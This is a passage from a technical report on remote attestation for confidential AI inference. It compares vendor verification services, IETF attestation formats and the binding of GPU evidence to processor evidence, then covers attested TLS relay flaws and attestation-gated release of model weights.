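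Intel's *Trust Domain Integrity Overview* describes a feature that replays the event log and compares the launch measurement and kernel hash with the customer's lists. The feature became generally available in June 2025, along with automatic updates of Google's firmware values (Intel, 2025). But customers have to write a policy that uses it. Intel warns them never to rely on the built-in default policy alone, because it confirms only that the service can verify the evidence, not that the machine is trustworthy.

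Microsoft says that Azure Attestation validates the firmware measurements of an AMD confidential virtual machine before the machine receives its disk keys. For Intel machines, Microsoft's *Azure Attestation EAT profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* defines a token that contains the debug setting and the firmware status, but the customer still needs a policy that specifies which values are acceptable.

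The services also define "up to date" differently. Intel checks a machine against Intel's newest status list. Google Cloud's status shows only that the firmware was current when Google began installing it, and Google doesn't guarantee that its machines keep up with Intel's list. In the September example, the same machine in Google's cloud could be listed as out of date in Intel's token and current in Google's. Microsoft's baseline for SGX can be older still. *Custom TCB baseline enforcement for SGX attestation (preview)* gives a default from November 2020, although customers can select newer baselines, up to February 2023. Microsoft keeps the default behind Intel's so that customers who are slow to update don't fail attestation.

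Glaze's complaint is therefore still fair, even though Intel's service can now do much more than Glaze described. A relying party can't switch services and assume that a pass means the same thing. The draft token format by Kostal and colleagues would help a little, because it separates values copied from the evidence from the verifier's own judgements.

For GPUs, customers have fewer independent verifiers to choose from than the table suggests, because Intel's service relies on NVIDIA's. It forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, checks the certificate on the reply, and copies the result into its own token (Intel, 2026). The customer gets one token covering the processor and up to eight GPUs, but Intel does not assess the GPU evidence independently. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. An optional local verifier avoids the live request but still depends on NVIDIA's data.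 Google Cloud's tokens cover a single H100, and their claim that confidential mode is on applies to the GPU's driver, not the whole device.

Someone also has to check the service that validates the evidence. A customer can confirm that the SGX enclave behind Microsoft's service is genuine and holds the key that signed the token. But the signer value that Microsoft provides for the final comparison identifies only who signed the enclave, so a malicious version would pass if Microsoft had signed it. NVIDIA also runs its service in an attested enclave, and it collects users' IP addresses and the unique identities of their GPUs.

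Google Cloud recommends its own attestation service only "if your trust model allows it". A customer who doubts Google can use Intel's service on Google's TDX machines, so that the company validating the evidence doesn't also run the servers. This is an improvement, but it doesn't help anyone who doubts Intel, which also made the processor. Intel made the service free in June 2025 for customers on the Microsoft, Google and IBM clouds. Its support for AMD's SEV-SNP was still in preview in 2025.

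### Running one's own verifier

The hospital can also run the checks itself instead of using these services. Glaze singles out Veraison, an open-source verifier from the chip designer Arm, because Arm has publicly documented all its inputs and outputs. Arm uses Veraison for its own CVM technology, so the hospital would first have to confirm that it can handle evidence from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Smaller tools cover single steps. Intel offers one that drafts policies for TDX machines. Google Cloud documents an open-source tool that collects GPU evidence on the server and can check it separately, so the hospital could run the check on its own computer.

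If the hospital runs its own verifier, it doesn't have to worry that a service has signed a false pass. It can also keep the raw evidence and check it again when a new flaw is discovered. It still depends on the chip makers for certificates, revocation and most firmware reference values.

Verifiers are hard to write well. Several of the high-severity flaws in WhatsApp's private AI service were in Meta's own checking code, and a hospital's engineers would probably make similar mistakes if they wrote their own verifier. A widely used verification service has specialists to maintain it and many customers who may notice an error.

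NVIDIA presents its cloud service as the best option in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The label is reasonable if the alternative is an unmeasured program on the server being checked. But a verifier on the hospital's own computer is as separate from that server as NVIDIA's service is.

Client software like Prem's or Tinfoil's is a good compromise because it runs on the customer's side and specialists maintain it. Prem's verifier works in a web browser and compares the measurements with signed reference values by default. But the company being checked also wrote the client, so the hospital should have its reviewer read one version, as with build H, and install updates only after another review. It could also require a pass from Intel's service before sending patient records. A small clinic with no reviewer could reasonably use Intel's service alone, with an explicit policy and PolicyMustMatch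 turned on.

A regulator has more reason to run its own verifier, because the company under inspection may also run the cloud service that would otherwise check the evidence. The regulator should ask for raw evidence as well as tokens, since a token records only one service's result under the policy and status list in use that day.

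## Combining Intel, AMD and NVIDIA evidence without a common standard

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA rely on similar cryptography but share little else, so if the hospital runs its own verifier, it needs separate code for the evidence from its provider's processors and the evidence from NVIDIA's GPUs. When the provider moves the service from Intel servers to AMD servers, the GPU code keeps working, but the hospital has to replace most of the processor code.

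### What the three makers don't share

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Quote, in Intel's own binary format | Attestation report, in AMD's own binary format | Signed SPDM measurements |
| What the measurements cover | The CVM's first code, then whatever the firmware and kernel record | What the hypervisor loads before launch | The GPU's firmware and settings |
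| Runtime registers | Four | None | None for the customer's software |
| Low-level firmware | A hash for the TDX module, version numbers for most of the rest | Version numbers | Hashes |
| Root certificate | Intel's | AMD's | NVIDIA's |
| Source of values for chip firmware | Status lists from Intel's provisioning service | AMD's security bulletins, from which the verifier's owner picks minimum versions | NVIDIA's RIM service |

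The second row causes the most trouble because the same rule can cover different amounts of software on different servers. Suppose the hospital requires the launch measurement to equal an approved value. On an AMD server whose launch image contains the hashes of the kernel and configuration, a match covers the software down to build H. On an Intel server, a match covers only the virtual firmware, so the hospital has to check the runtime registers for the rest.

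The formats also vary within one company. AMD added fields for the processor's model in version 3 of its report, so under Glaze's draft profile for AMD evidence, verifiers read those fields only in version 3 or later. NVIDIA publishes reference values in two formats. According to a page on the IETF's wiki, in April 2025 the ConnectX-7 network card was the only product with a file in the newer format, and every GPU and switch still used the older one.

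### One policy, written three times

Take a rule that any customer might adopt: approved software on patched hardware.

On an Intel server, the verifier's code parses the quote, follows the certificates to Intel's root, and compares the launch measurement and registers with the values for build H. It then looks up the firmware in Intel's status list, and the hospital decides which security advisories it can tolerate and for how long.

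On an AMD server, the code first has to determine which kind of key signed the report. One kind identifies a chip and the other identifies only a cloud company, which the hospital may not want to accept. The launch measurement may be enough to show that the software is approved, or the code may also have to check a virtual TPM. AMD has no status list that shows whether the server is patched, so the hospital compares the report's version numbers with minimums it chose itself. It also has to decide which of the report's four sets of versions must meet those minimums.

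For the GPU, the code parses an SPDM response, queries NVIDIA's revocation service, downloads the reference files for the reported driver and VBIOS, and compares the measurement records against them. The hospital can't use its list of approved software for this check because the GPU's report contains no hash of build H. "Approved" here means NVIDIA approved the firmware. To define "patched", the hospital again has to set a minimum version.

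A server can pass all three checks, but Intel decides what counts as "patched" in the first, while the hospital largely decides in the other two. An auditor who reads "hardware patched: yes" in a log would need to know which processor the server had before relying on that entry.

An operator can check each vendor's evidence separately and then combine the verdicts. The policy in *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, part of NVIDIA's design for protecting model weights, allows a key to be released only if both the processor's patch level and the GPU's measurements are acceptable. But someone has to load the processor's reference values and register the hash of the confidential virtual machine's image beforehand.

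### How Cohere handles two kinds of processor

Cohere, a company that develops language models, sells private deployments that run on either AMD or Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs. The customer runs a Cohere program called a proxy on its own computers. The proxy checks the deployment, encrypts each request and sends it. As Cohere's documentation explains, it follows a different procedure for each processor:

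| | AMD deployment | Intel deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the processor's evidence | The proxy, on the customer's computers | Intel Trust Authority |
| Who compares the GPU's measurements | NVIDIA's service | NVIDIA's service, through Intel's |
| Who chooses the nonce | The proxy | Intel Trust Authority |
| What the proxy receives | Raw processor evidence and NVIDIA's signed verdict | A token that is valid for a few minutes |
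| How the policy reaches the verifier | The proxy downloads a signed release | Cohere registers the policy with Intel, and the token gives its name and hash |

In RATS terms, the AMD deployment uses the background-check model and the Intel deployment uses the passport model. If the policy doesn't match, the proxy refuses the connection on AMD, and Intel issues no token on TDX.

Both procedures protect the connection the same way. The CVM creates an encryption key pair and puts the public key in the data field of its evidence. The proxy encrypts requests with that key, so the load balancer and the network can forward requests but can't read them. Without this step, a dishonest host could show the proxy genuine evidence from a CVM and then receive the prompts itself.

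Cohere publishes both policies in signed releases on GitHub, with entries in a public transparency log. It also publishes the source of the software inside the CVM and makes the build reproducible, so the hospital's reviewer can calculate the expected measurements.

The proxy selects the right procedure automatically, which is convenient but hides a difference in whom the hospital has to trust. With an AMD deployment, the hospital relies on AMD for the hardware and on NVIDIA for the GPU and its verdict, but does its own check of the processor. With an Intel deployment, it relies on Intel for both the processor and the verdict on it. Intel offers a partial remedy called Faithful Verification, in which a customer submits a token and receives evidence that every part of Intel's service that helped to issue it was running unmodified code in SGX enclaves. This protects the hospital against a rogue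 employee at the service, but not against Intel itself.

Cohere's solution works, and the customer doesn't have to write any parsing code, but Cohere now maintains two procedures to handle the differences. Tinfoil and Prem have written their own client software, so a hospital that used all three companies would have to review three programs.

### Four standards and the jobs they do

The IETF's working group on remote attestation is developing formats that could replace some of this duplicated work. Four of them matter here.

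The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) standardises the names and encoding of claims, which are statements such as the nonce, the hardware model or a device's identity. One token can contain a separate group of claims for each component. A program that understands EAT can find the nonce in any such token, but not in an Intel quote or an AMD report, because neither is an EAT.

The Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW) labels its contents with their format, so a receiver knows which parser to use. Birkholz, Smith and colleagues (2024) designed it in *RATS Conceptual Messages Wrapper (CMW)* to hold evidence, endorsements, reference values or results, and to combine several of these in one message. A server could send its processor and GPU evidence together this way, but the verifier would still need both parsers because the wrapper doesn't translate the contents.

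Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (CoRIM), define a common format for the reference values and endorsements a verifier needs from manufacturers and software builders. They expect each supplier to describe only the parts it knows best. For the hospital's server, NVIDIA could supply a file for the GPU, Intel one for the TDX module, and the provider one for build H.

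*EAT Attestation Results* (EAR; Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) standardises the verifier's verdict with four grades: "affirming", "warning", "contraindicated", and "none" if the verifier makes no claim. Each component gets its own grade, and the overall grade can't be better than the worst of them. If the processor gets "affirming" and one of eight GPUs gets "warning", the server can get "warning" at best.

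| Format | Job | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EAT | Claims | Finished: RFC 9711, April 2025 |
| CMW | Wrapping and bundling messages | Finished: RFC 9999, July 2026 |
| CoRIM | Reference values and endorsements | Version 12 of the draft, 1 November 2026, in the working group's final round of comments |
| EAR | Attestation results | Version 4 of the draft, 26 May 2026, waiting for another document that it refers to |

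*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)* (Birkholz, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is the final version of the wrapper. EAR is the least finished of the four. Its May version was due to expire on 27 November, and its security considerations section contains only a heading and the word "TODO".

EAR would help relying parties more than verifiers. A developer's key service that accepts results from the verification services of Intel, Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA currently needs code for four kinds of token. With EAR, it would need code for only one. A verifier that reads evidence from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA needs three parsers with or without EAR. The hospital would therefore benefit if it relied on another party's verdict, but hardly at all if it checked the raw evidence itself.

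### How vendor profiles bring the differences back

CoRIM could reduce the verifier's work because it gives reference values from different makers a common structure. But Birkholz and colleagues made it extensible, since devices differ between makers and even within one maker's products, and future devices will report things that nobody measures today. A maker can write a profile, a document that specifies how its products use CoRIM and what they add to it.

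*Intel Profile for Remote Attestation* (Beaney, Chinchilla and colleagues, 2026) adds measurement types for security advisories, firmware status and firmware dates. It also lets a reference value contain a test instead of a fixed value. For example, a file can require a version number "greater than" some value, or a string that belongs to a given set. A verifier has to evaluate these tests to comply with the profile, so a program that understands only basic CoRIM can't fully use Intel's files. Basic CoRIM has its own way of writing a minimum version, so a verifier may encounter two ways of expressing the same requirement.

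The AMD profile, which Glaze wrote at Google, takes a different approach and adds no new types of measurement. It gives each field of AMD's report a number, such as 641 for the launch measurement, and stores many of the fields as raw bytes that a verifier needs AMD's manual to interpret. But it translates AMD's debugging bit into a general CoRIM flag, which a verifier can check without knowing where AMD stores the bit.

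Version numbers are harder to translate. AMD packs the versions of several components into one 64-bit field, with the microcode version in the most significant position. Glaze's profile represents this field as a single number. CoRIM's basic test for a minimum version asks whether one number is at least as large as another. In decimal shorthand, with two digits for each component, a verifier that applied this test to the packed field could make the following mistake:

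| | Microcode | SEV-SNP firmware | Security operating system | Boot loader | As one number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required minimum | 72 | 23 | 00 | 10 | 72230010 |
| Server | 73 | 23 | 00 | 09 | 73230009 |

The server passes because its number is larger, although its boot loader is older than the required version. To catch this, the verifier has to unpack the number and compare each component separately, which requires AMD-specific code even though the reference value arrived in a common format.

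The profiles also show signs of separate development. Standard formats often have registered numbers that tell a receiver the content type. Glaze's December 2024 draft requests the numbers 10572 and 10573 for two AMD formats, and the Intel profile by Beaney and colleagues lists the same numbers for two Intel formats. The AMD draft also describes the host-supplied data as 48 bytes long in one place, although it takes up 32 bytes in the report. Reviewers could easily fix such errors, but that draft expired in June 2025, and Glaze's July 2025 revision was due to expire in January 2026. Intel's profile was due to expire on 29 November 2026.

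NVIDIA's files show a different problem: a draft keeps changing after companies start to use it. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* specifies version 6 of the CoRIM draft for the company's network devices, though this may change once the standard is final. Version 7 removed two outer labels from the format, so the engineer who examined the ConnectX-7 file for the IETF's wiki had to strip them out before a current tool could read it. The file also named no profile. Its measurements identified the vendor but not the product, so a verifier with many such files couldn't search the measurements for one product without adding its own identifier.

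Arm is also writing a profile for its own kind of CVM, *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Deshpande and Fossati, 2026). Each profile is reasonable by itself, since a format that left out Intel's advisories or AMD's separate version sets would discard information that verifiers need. But the number of profiles and the amount of code needed to handle them grow with the number of makers.

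Verifiers also have no common way to download reference values. The working group has discussed a shared interface, but according to the IETF's wiki, the group reached no conclusion. A verifier therefore has to support each maker's web service as well as each maker's profile.

### Tying the GPU's report to the processor's

Even with perfect parsers, a dishonest operator can fool a verifier that checks each report separately. Suppose the operator has two servers. Server A runs the approved CVM, but its GPU has altered firmware. Server B has an unmodified GPU in confidential mode. When the hospital sends a nonce, the operator gets a quote from A's processor and passes the same nonce to B's GPU, which signs a fresh report. Both signatures are valid, both nonces match, and every measurement is on an approved list. The operator can then try to send the hospital's prompts to A's GPU.

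Using one nonce for both devices shows that the reports are recent, but not that they come from the same server. The verifier needs a binding, a cryptographic link between the two reports.

The approved software in the CVM can provide one, as in Tinfoil's design, by checking the GPU at the other end of its encrypted session before starting the model. The hospital then knows that the GPU that passed the check is the one that will receive its prompts.

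An outside verifier may want to see the link itself. The software can then compute a hash and put it in the 64-byte data field that the processor signs:

$$d = H(n \,\|\, K \,\|\, G)$$

Here $n$ is the nonce, $K$ is the public key for the hospital's connection, and $G$ is the GPU's report. The verifier recomputes $d$ from the messages it received. If the operator has swapped in another GPU's report, the result differs from the signed value. This check works only if the software takes $G$ from the GPU at the other end of its encrypted session. If it accepted any report the host handed over, the processor would sign the mismatched pair.

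The operator could still relay the entire encrypted session from A's processor to B's GPU. The prompts would then be readable only inside the approved CVM and an approved GPU, so the operator would gain little through software alone. But the GPU might be in a building the hospital never agreed to, where somebody could attack it physically.

*An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026) points out that a verifier currently has to collect a separately signed response from each of a server's devices, which can number in the dozens, and work out for itself which ones belong together. The September 2026 draft, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, would have one root of trust in the server sign a token containing its own measurements and a hash of every other device's evidence. The devices' original evidence travels alongside the token. All of it must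 contain the same nonce, and the verifier must check each device's signature as well as the token's.

The program that collects the evidence doesn't need to be trusted, because it can't forge a signature. But it can omit or mislabel a device, so the verifier needs a trusted list of the devices that the server should contain. For example, if the list identifies eight GPUs, the verifier can detect that one is missing or has been replaced. Sun and colleagues state that their token doesn't prove which physical slot a device occupies or rule out a relay. The draft covers the operator's view of the machine and excludes a tenant's CVM, so the hospital couldn't use it in place of the link between its own CVM and GPU. It also keeps each device's evidence in its original format, so the verifier still needs a parser for each format.

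Another draft, from the IETF (2026), covers devices such as GPUs and network cards that an operator assigns to a CVM. It applies to CVMs from Arm, AMD and Intel, so it could eventually give verifiers one format for evidence from these devices.

### The July 2026 draft from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA

The most direct attempt to combine processor and GPU results is the draft by Kostal and colleagues. It defines an EAR for an Intel TDX virtual machine with one or more NVIDIA GPUs. The result has three kinds of component:

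- **The TDX part** contains the measurements from the quote, the firmware's status and date, and the advisories that apply.
- **The guest part** describes the operating system in the CVM, based mainly on a TPM, and can supply a public key for sending secrets to the CVM.
- **The GPU part** contains results from NVIDIA's verifier for one GPU, including its certificates, its reference files and any measurements that didn't match. A server with several GPUs has several of these parts.

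Another field in the GPU part records why the GPU was checked. An operator can query a GPU over the management network to manage its equipment, or the CVM can query it before using it for confidential work. The field lets a key service reject a result that the verifier produced for the operator's inventory.

Under the draft's basic rule, a relying party should release a secret only if the verifier has established that every component is trustworthy and that all of them belong together. The draft has no provision for trusting seven GPUs out of eight. The rule is sensible for a developer's weights, because a program that splits a model across eight GPUs sends part of it to each.

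A verifier uses the `ear_all_submods_bound` claim to report whether the components are provably bound to each other. Its value can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The draft doesn't specify what the verifier has to check before reporting "true", so two verifiers could use different tests. A relying party that cares about substitution should find out which test its verifier uses.

The bound claim is also optional, and basic EAR doesn't include it. Fossati and colleagues require a receiver to ignore any claim it doesn't know. A key service with a general EAR reader could therefore see an overall grade of "affirming", ignore a bound claim of "false", and release the key. The service needs an explicit rule that the claim must be present and "true". The drafts also use different names for the group of values the chip reports. Kostal and colleagues call it `ear_evidence_claims`, but version 4 of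 EAR calls it `ear_attester_claims`, so a general reader would skip the measurements as well.

The sample result in the draft shows how much a common format leaves to the verifier. The overall grade and the grade of every component are "affirming", but the status of the processor's firmware is "OutOfDate", with two Intel advisories. In the GPU part, the verifier found no reference values for two groups of measurements, one for the chip's fuses and one for some of its firmware. The sample is only an illustration, and it mixes the names of a Hopper chip and a Blackwell chip. Still, it follows the EAR rule about the worst grade, because the verifier gave both components good grades. A hospital that read only the overall grade would send patient records to a server with known firmware flaws.

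The draft covers only Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It assumes that the hardware stays fixed after setup, so the platform must block anyone from adding a GPU to a running CVM, and any hardware change requires a new check. It also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink.

The last assumption rules out many large models, because GPUs that split a model between them exchange data computed from users' prompts. Even an eight-GPU Blackwell server that encrypts this traffic falls outside the draft's trust model. As written, the draft suits one GPU running a whole model, or several GPUs working independently.

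The format is still changing. In the May version by Kostal and colleagues, many names in the guest part began with `azurevm_`. The July version changed that prefix to `tpm_`, which makes the format less specific to Microsoft's cloud but breaks any parser written for the May names.

The draft is an individual submission, meaning the IETF's working group hasn't adopted it, and it expires on 20 January 2027. By early December 2026, no later version and no counterpart for AMD processors had appeared. A company like Cohere, which uses both Intel and AMD processors, would still have to maintain two procedures if it followed the draft.

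### One format or several

The best argument for a single standard is that verification code is easy to get wrong, as Meta did in WhatsApp's private AI service. A common format would let companies share a few well-tested verification programs and let auditors compare results from different clouds without learning each cloud's terminology.

A flaw in a shared program could also affect many verifiers at once. For example, if most of them used the same EAR library and it accepted a forged signature, an attacker could fool them all. Choosing a common format too early is another risk, because a format limited to what all three makers report today would leave out Intel's runtime registers and AMD's record of the firmware in use at launch, which both help verifiers detect attacks.

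Variety is more valuable in chips than in attestation formats. When researchers published the Fabricked attack on AMD processors, a provider with both Intel and AMD servers could have moved its most sensitive work to Intel until it had installed AMD's patches. This is realistic only if customers can check both kinds of evidence, so a common result format would make it easier to use varied hardware. Variety does not protect against every attack, since TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD.

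The most promising arrangement is therefore to standardise the envelope and the verdict, but leave the evidence in each maker's format. Relying parties would get one kind of verdict, and a customer or regulator who doubted it could check the original signatures in the envelope. EAR already allows a verifier to include the raw evidence. The hospital should ask for this evidence and store it, because the overall verdict is a summary that it may need to check.

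A common format would not solve the harder problems. Someone who has stolen an attestation key could still sign a correctly formatted EAT. NVIDIA and the cloud companies can publish reference values in CoRIM for firmware that outsiders still can't read or rebuild. Customers would still disagree about how long to accept a server with a known flaw. No format can supply a measurement that the chip didn't take, so an AMD report translated into CoRIM would still give version numbers where a reviewer would want hashes.

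## Delivering the proof to outsiders

The hospital's client can verify every signature and measurement and still send its prompts to the wrong machine. The evidence describes only the CVM that produced it, so the client must also confirm that this CVM holds the key that will decrypt the prompts.

Ordinary web encryption doesn't confirm what software a server runs. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, relies on a certificate authority to vouch that a public key belongs to a name, such as the provider's web address. Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, notes that a compromised server can still present a valid certificate. In addition, the encrypted connection often ends at a load balancer, a machine that shares requests among servers, and the provider can read whatever the load balancer decrypts.

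### A key made inside the CVM

The usual remedy, which Cohere also uses, is to put the CVM's own encryption key under the processor's signature. The prototype in *OpenPcc*, which ran the Llama 3 8B model on Intel TDX and one H100, shows how this works:

1. When the CVM starts, its software generates a key pair. The private key never leaves the CVM.
2. The CVM asks for evidence. The processor's 64-byte data field receives a hash of the verifier's nonce and the CVM's public key.
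3. Intel Trust Authority checks the processor and GPU evidence and signs a token that contains this hash.
4. The client receives the token and the public key. It checks Intel's signature, compares the token with its policy, and recomputes the hash.
5. If everything matches, the client and the CVM derive a shared key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, and the client encrypts the prompt with it.

The signed hash is like the one that ties a GPU's report to the processor's, but it covers only the nonce $n$ and the public key $K$:

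$$d = H(n \,\|\, K)$$

Suppose the nonce is 30 and the CVM's public key is 19. Using the two-digit hash from earlier, the processor signs 12, the remainder when 3019 is divided by 97. If someone on the network replaces the key with their own, 08, the client computes 1, which doesn't match the signed 12, so it sends nothing.

The gateway that forwards the requests can't read them, so it doesn't need to run in a TEE. It can also save time by reusing tokens. Collecting and checking fresh evidence took about 2 seconds, while the client's checks took 1.5 milliseconds. A token lasts five minutes, and if 100 requests share one, the average time falls to about 22 milliseconds per request. Reusing tokens means the client accepts evidence that may be five minutes old.

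Two of the prototype's choices would be wrong for the hospital. Its policy accepts processors whose firmware status is "OutOfDate", which lets in machines with known flaws. The CVM also keeps the same key pair until it restarts, so anyone who extracted the private key could decrypt every request to that CVM since startup, including any they had recorded earlier. Changing the keys more often would limit the damage.

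### Attested TLS and the 2026 findings

Other products send the evidence as part of the TLS connection, which is called attested TLS. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys. In intra-handshake attestation, the server sends its evidence during the handshake.

A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied whether this ties the evidence to the connection. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that they tested seven binding methods with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The methods used nonces, the server's public key, a value from early in the handshake, and combinations of these. None prevented relay attacks, in which a client accepts evidence from a machine other than the one it is talking to.

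Diversion is a separate problem, which Sardar and other colleagues analysed in a companion paper. In a diversion attack, the client reaches a machine other than the one it intended, and that machine may be genuine and run the approved software. Relay and diversion attacks need different remedies, though SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) treats them as one flaw. Preventing relay attacks requires tying the evidence to the connection's secret keys, while preventing diversion, according to Mihalcea, requires tying it to an identifier that the infrastructure provider has given the machine.

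Van Lare (2026) explains in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the relay problem arises because the server sends its evidence before the key that will encrypt the application's data exists, so the evidence can't commit to that key. Van Lare, who works for Anjuna, a seller of confidential computing software, stresses that the chips and their signatures still work as designed. That is correct, but a customer's client can accept a genuine report from the wrong machine.

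To exploit the published vulnerability, an attacker must control the network and have obtained a short-lived private key from a genuine CVM. Sardar and colleagues argue that an attacker can get the key without physical access, for example if the CVM generates a predictable one. They cite a flaw that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return poorly random numbers while reporting success, but they don't claim that it broke any particular attested TLS product. For the hospital, then, someone who can extract secrets from one server, as the TEE.fail researchers did, is a bigger danger than an ordinary network intruder.

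The vulnerability has an official severity score of 7.5 out of 10, the same as Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that exposed web servers' memory. Sardar and colleagues compare this with 5.9 for Fabricked and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores support that ranking poorly, because TEE.fail, which Intel and AMD place outside their threat models, has no score.

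Developers responded in different ways:

| Product or project | Response or status |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, a platform for confidential AI work | Published the first advisory in March 2026 and changed its binding method; published two more critical advisories in August |
| The Confidential Computing Consortium's attested TLS project | Archived the vulnerable code in July |
| Privasys, which develops software for TEEs | Moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake in September |
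| Contrast, Edgeless Systems' software for running containers in CVMs | Published an advisory in July; versions before 1.16.0 are affected |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Still vulnerable in September, according to Sardar and colleagues |

The Cocos AI developers Oina and Miladinovic report in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that their new design achieves "Level 2 binding". On the scale Sardar's team uses, level 2 ties the evidence to the key that encrypts the handshake, and level 3, the strongest, ties it to the key that encrypts the application's data. Sardar's team doubts that attestation during the handshake can reach level 3 by itself. Cocos AI has therefore closed the published hole but has not reached level 3.

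Contrast was vulnerable because it accepted valid evidence from any machine with the expected software and firmware, according to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026). Sardar and colleagues' September draft still counts Contrast as vulnerable, so the two sources disagree on whether the problem has been resolved. A client can accept evidence only from particular machines, but it then needs a trustworthy list of their chip identifiers. Participants in the IETF's discussions have asked where that list would come from.

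*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that a machine prove which organisation it belongs to. It argues that redirecting a client to another machine does harm only if an attacker can physically reach that machine. Like guards at the site, such proof helps the hospital more than a regulator that suspects the organisation itself.

WhatsApp's case also shows a limit of conventional audits. Two security firms had reviewed the service, but Sardar and colleagues note that such reviews often omit formal analysis, the mathematical method used to find this flaw. An auditor who reads the source code line by line can miss an attack that depends on the order of messages between several machines.

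### The IETF's search for a standard

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is trying to standardise attested connections, but it had not chosen a protocol by late summer 2026. In a March poll on adopting a draft of use cases, six participants were in favour, none were against and 13 had no opinion, according to the minutes of the *SEAT Working Group meeting*. The group later adopted the draft, which Mihalcea edits.

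Under the draft's security goals, evidence should be fresh and tied to both the connection and the machine, and the client should be able to request new evidence while the connection is open. Attestation should also add to the ordinary certificate check instead of replacing it. Mihalcea also raises a privacy problem. When a client asks an outside verifier to judge each server, the verifier learns who is talking to which server, and when.

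Two competing proposals differ on when to send the evidence. A July draft published through the IETF sends it after the handshake, when both sides already have the connection's keys. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026) sends it during the handshake. Sardar and colleagues say that the handshake part of Sheffer's proposal still doesn't prevent relay attacks. The proposal also attests again after the handshake, which might prevent them, but Sardar and colleagues ask why anyone would then need the handshake part.

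If the server attests after the handshake, the connection is open before the check finishes, so a careless application could send a patient's record too early. A participant raised this problem at a November 2025 meeting, according to the IETF's *SEAT* minutes, and observed that nobody seemed to be analysing it formally. The problem looks manageable, because a client library can hold back all data until the evidence passes. A connection that stays open for hours needs repeated checks anyway, so attesting after the handshake is probably the better basis for a standard.

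### Releasing the model's key

The developer of a secret model has the opposite problem from the hospital. It has to send its weights to a machine that somebody else may control. Attestation-gated key release lets it store the weights there in encrypted form and keep the key elsewhere:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and copies them to the server.
2. The CVM starts, creates a key pair, and sends its evidence, including a hash of the public key, to the developer's key service.
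3. The key service checks the evidence against its list of approved builds, chips and firmware.
4. If the evidence passes, the service encrypts the weights' key with the CVM's public key and sends it.
5. The CVM decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPU over the encrypted link.

The same method works for disks. *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (2026), a talk listed under All Systems Go!, describes changes to open-source Linux tools that store a disk's passphrase with a key broker. The CVM encrypts its disk with a random key at first boot and must pass the broker's check to get that key at every later boot.

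Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains why large services need this. Their machines start and stop all the time, but have to share secrets that outlive any one machine. In Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, a program normally gets its secrets by presenting an identity issued by Kubernetes. The operator controls Kubernetes, so this doesn't protect the secrets from the operator.

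A key service checks a machine only when it hands over the key. If the developer withdraws approval of a build on Monday, a server that started on Sunday still has the weights in memory. The developer can refuse the server's next key request, but ending the current session requires either a limit on how long a server may run or measured software that erases the weights on command. The service must also stay online, or no new server can start.

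Van Lare recommends replacing attested TLS with a related method. The operator attests each TEE, gives a shared secret only to those that pass, and uses the secret to set up their connections. This works well between servers but is less useful for a doctor's laptop, which has no TEE in which to keep the secret. Van Lare overstates the protection by saying that it makes diversion impossible, since someone with a stolen attestation key could pass the check and receive the secret.

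### One server, two parties to satisfy

The 2025 design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers both kinds of customer. The model's owner wants to keep the weights secret from the cloud provider and the users. The user wants to keep prompts and answers secret from the cloud provider and the model's owner. Because the weights and the prompts follow different paths through the server, the paper treats the two goals as separate, and a system can meet one or both.

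Each party wants to audit the path its own data takes. The developer checks that the program can't copy the weights out, while the user checks that it doesn't store or log prompts. A program can pass the first audit and fail the second. For example, a key service run by the developer would release the key to the weights to a build that records every prompt, as long as the developer had approved that build. A user such as a hospital therefore can't treat a successful key release as evidence of privacy.

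The paper suggests that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to block its own access to the weights too, by keeping them inside TEEs from the start of training. No employee could then copy them directly.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the company's research on a system that keeps most of the inference server outside the trusted boundary, where engineers can change it often. A small program called the loader runs in a separate virtual machine, decrypts data, passes it to the accelerator and encrypts the results. It accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it. A key server releases the decryption keys after checking a TPM's record of how the loader booted.

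This keeps the amount of code to audit small, but it gives an outsider less assurance than the CVM designs do. Anthropic wrote that there was no well-established way yet for accelerators to share encrypted memory with the host, so it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. The prompt also passes unencrypted through a separate server that prepares it for the model, so that server must be equally secure.

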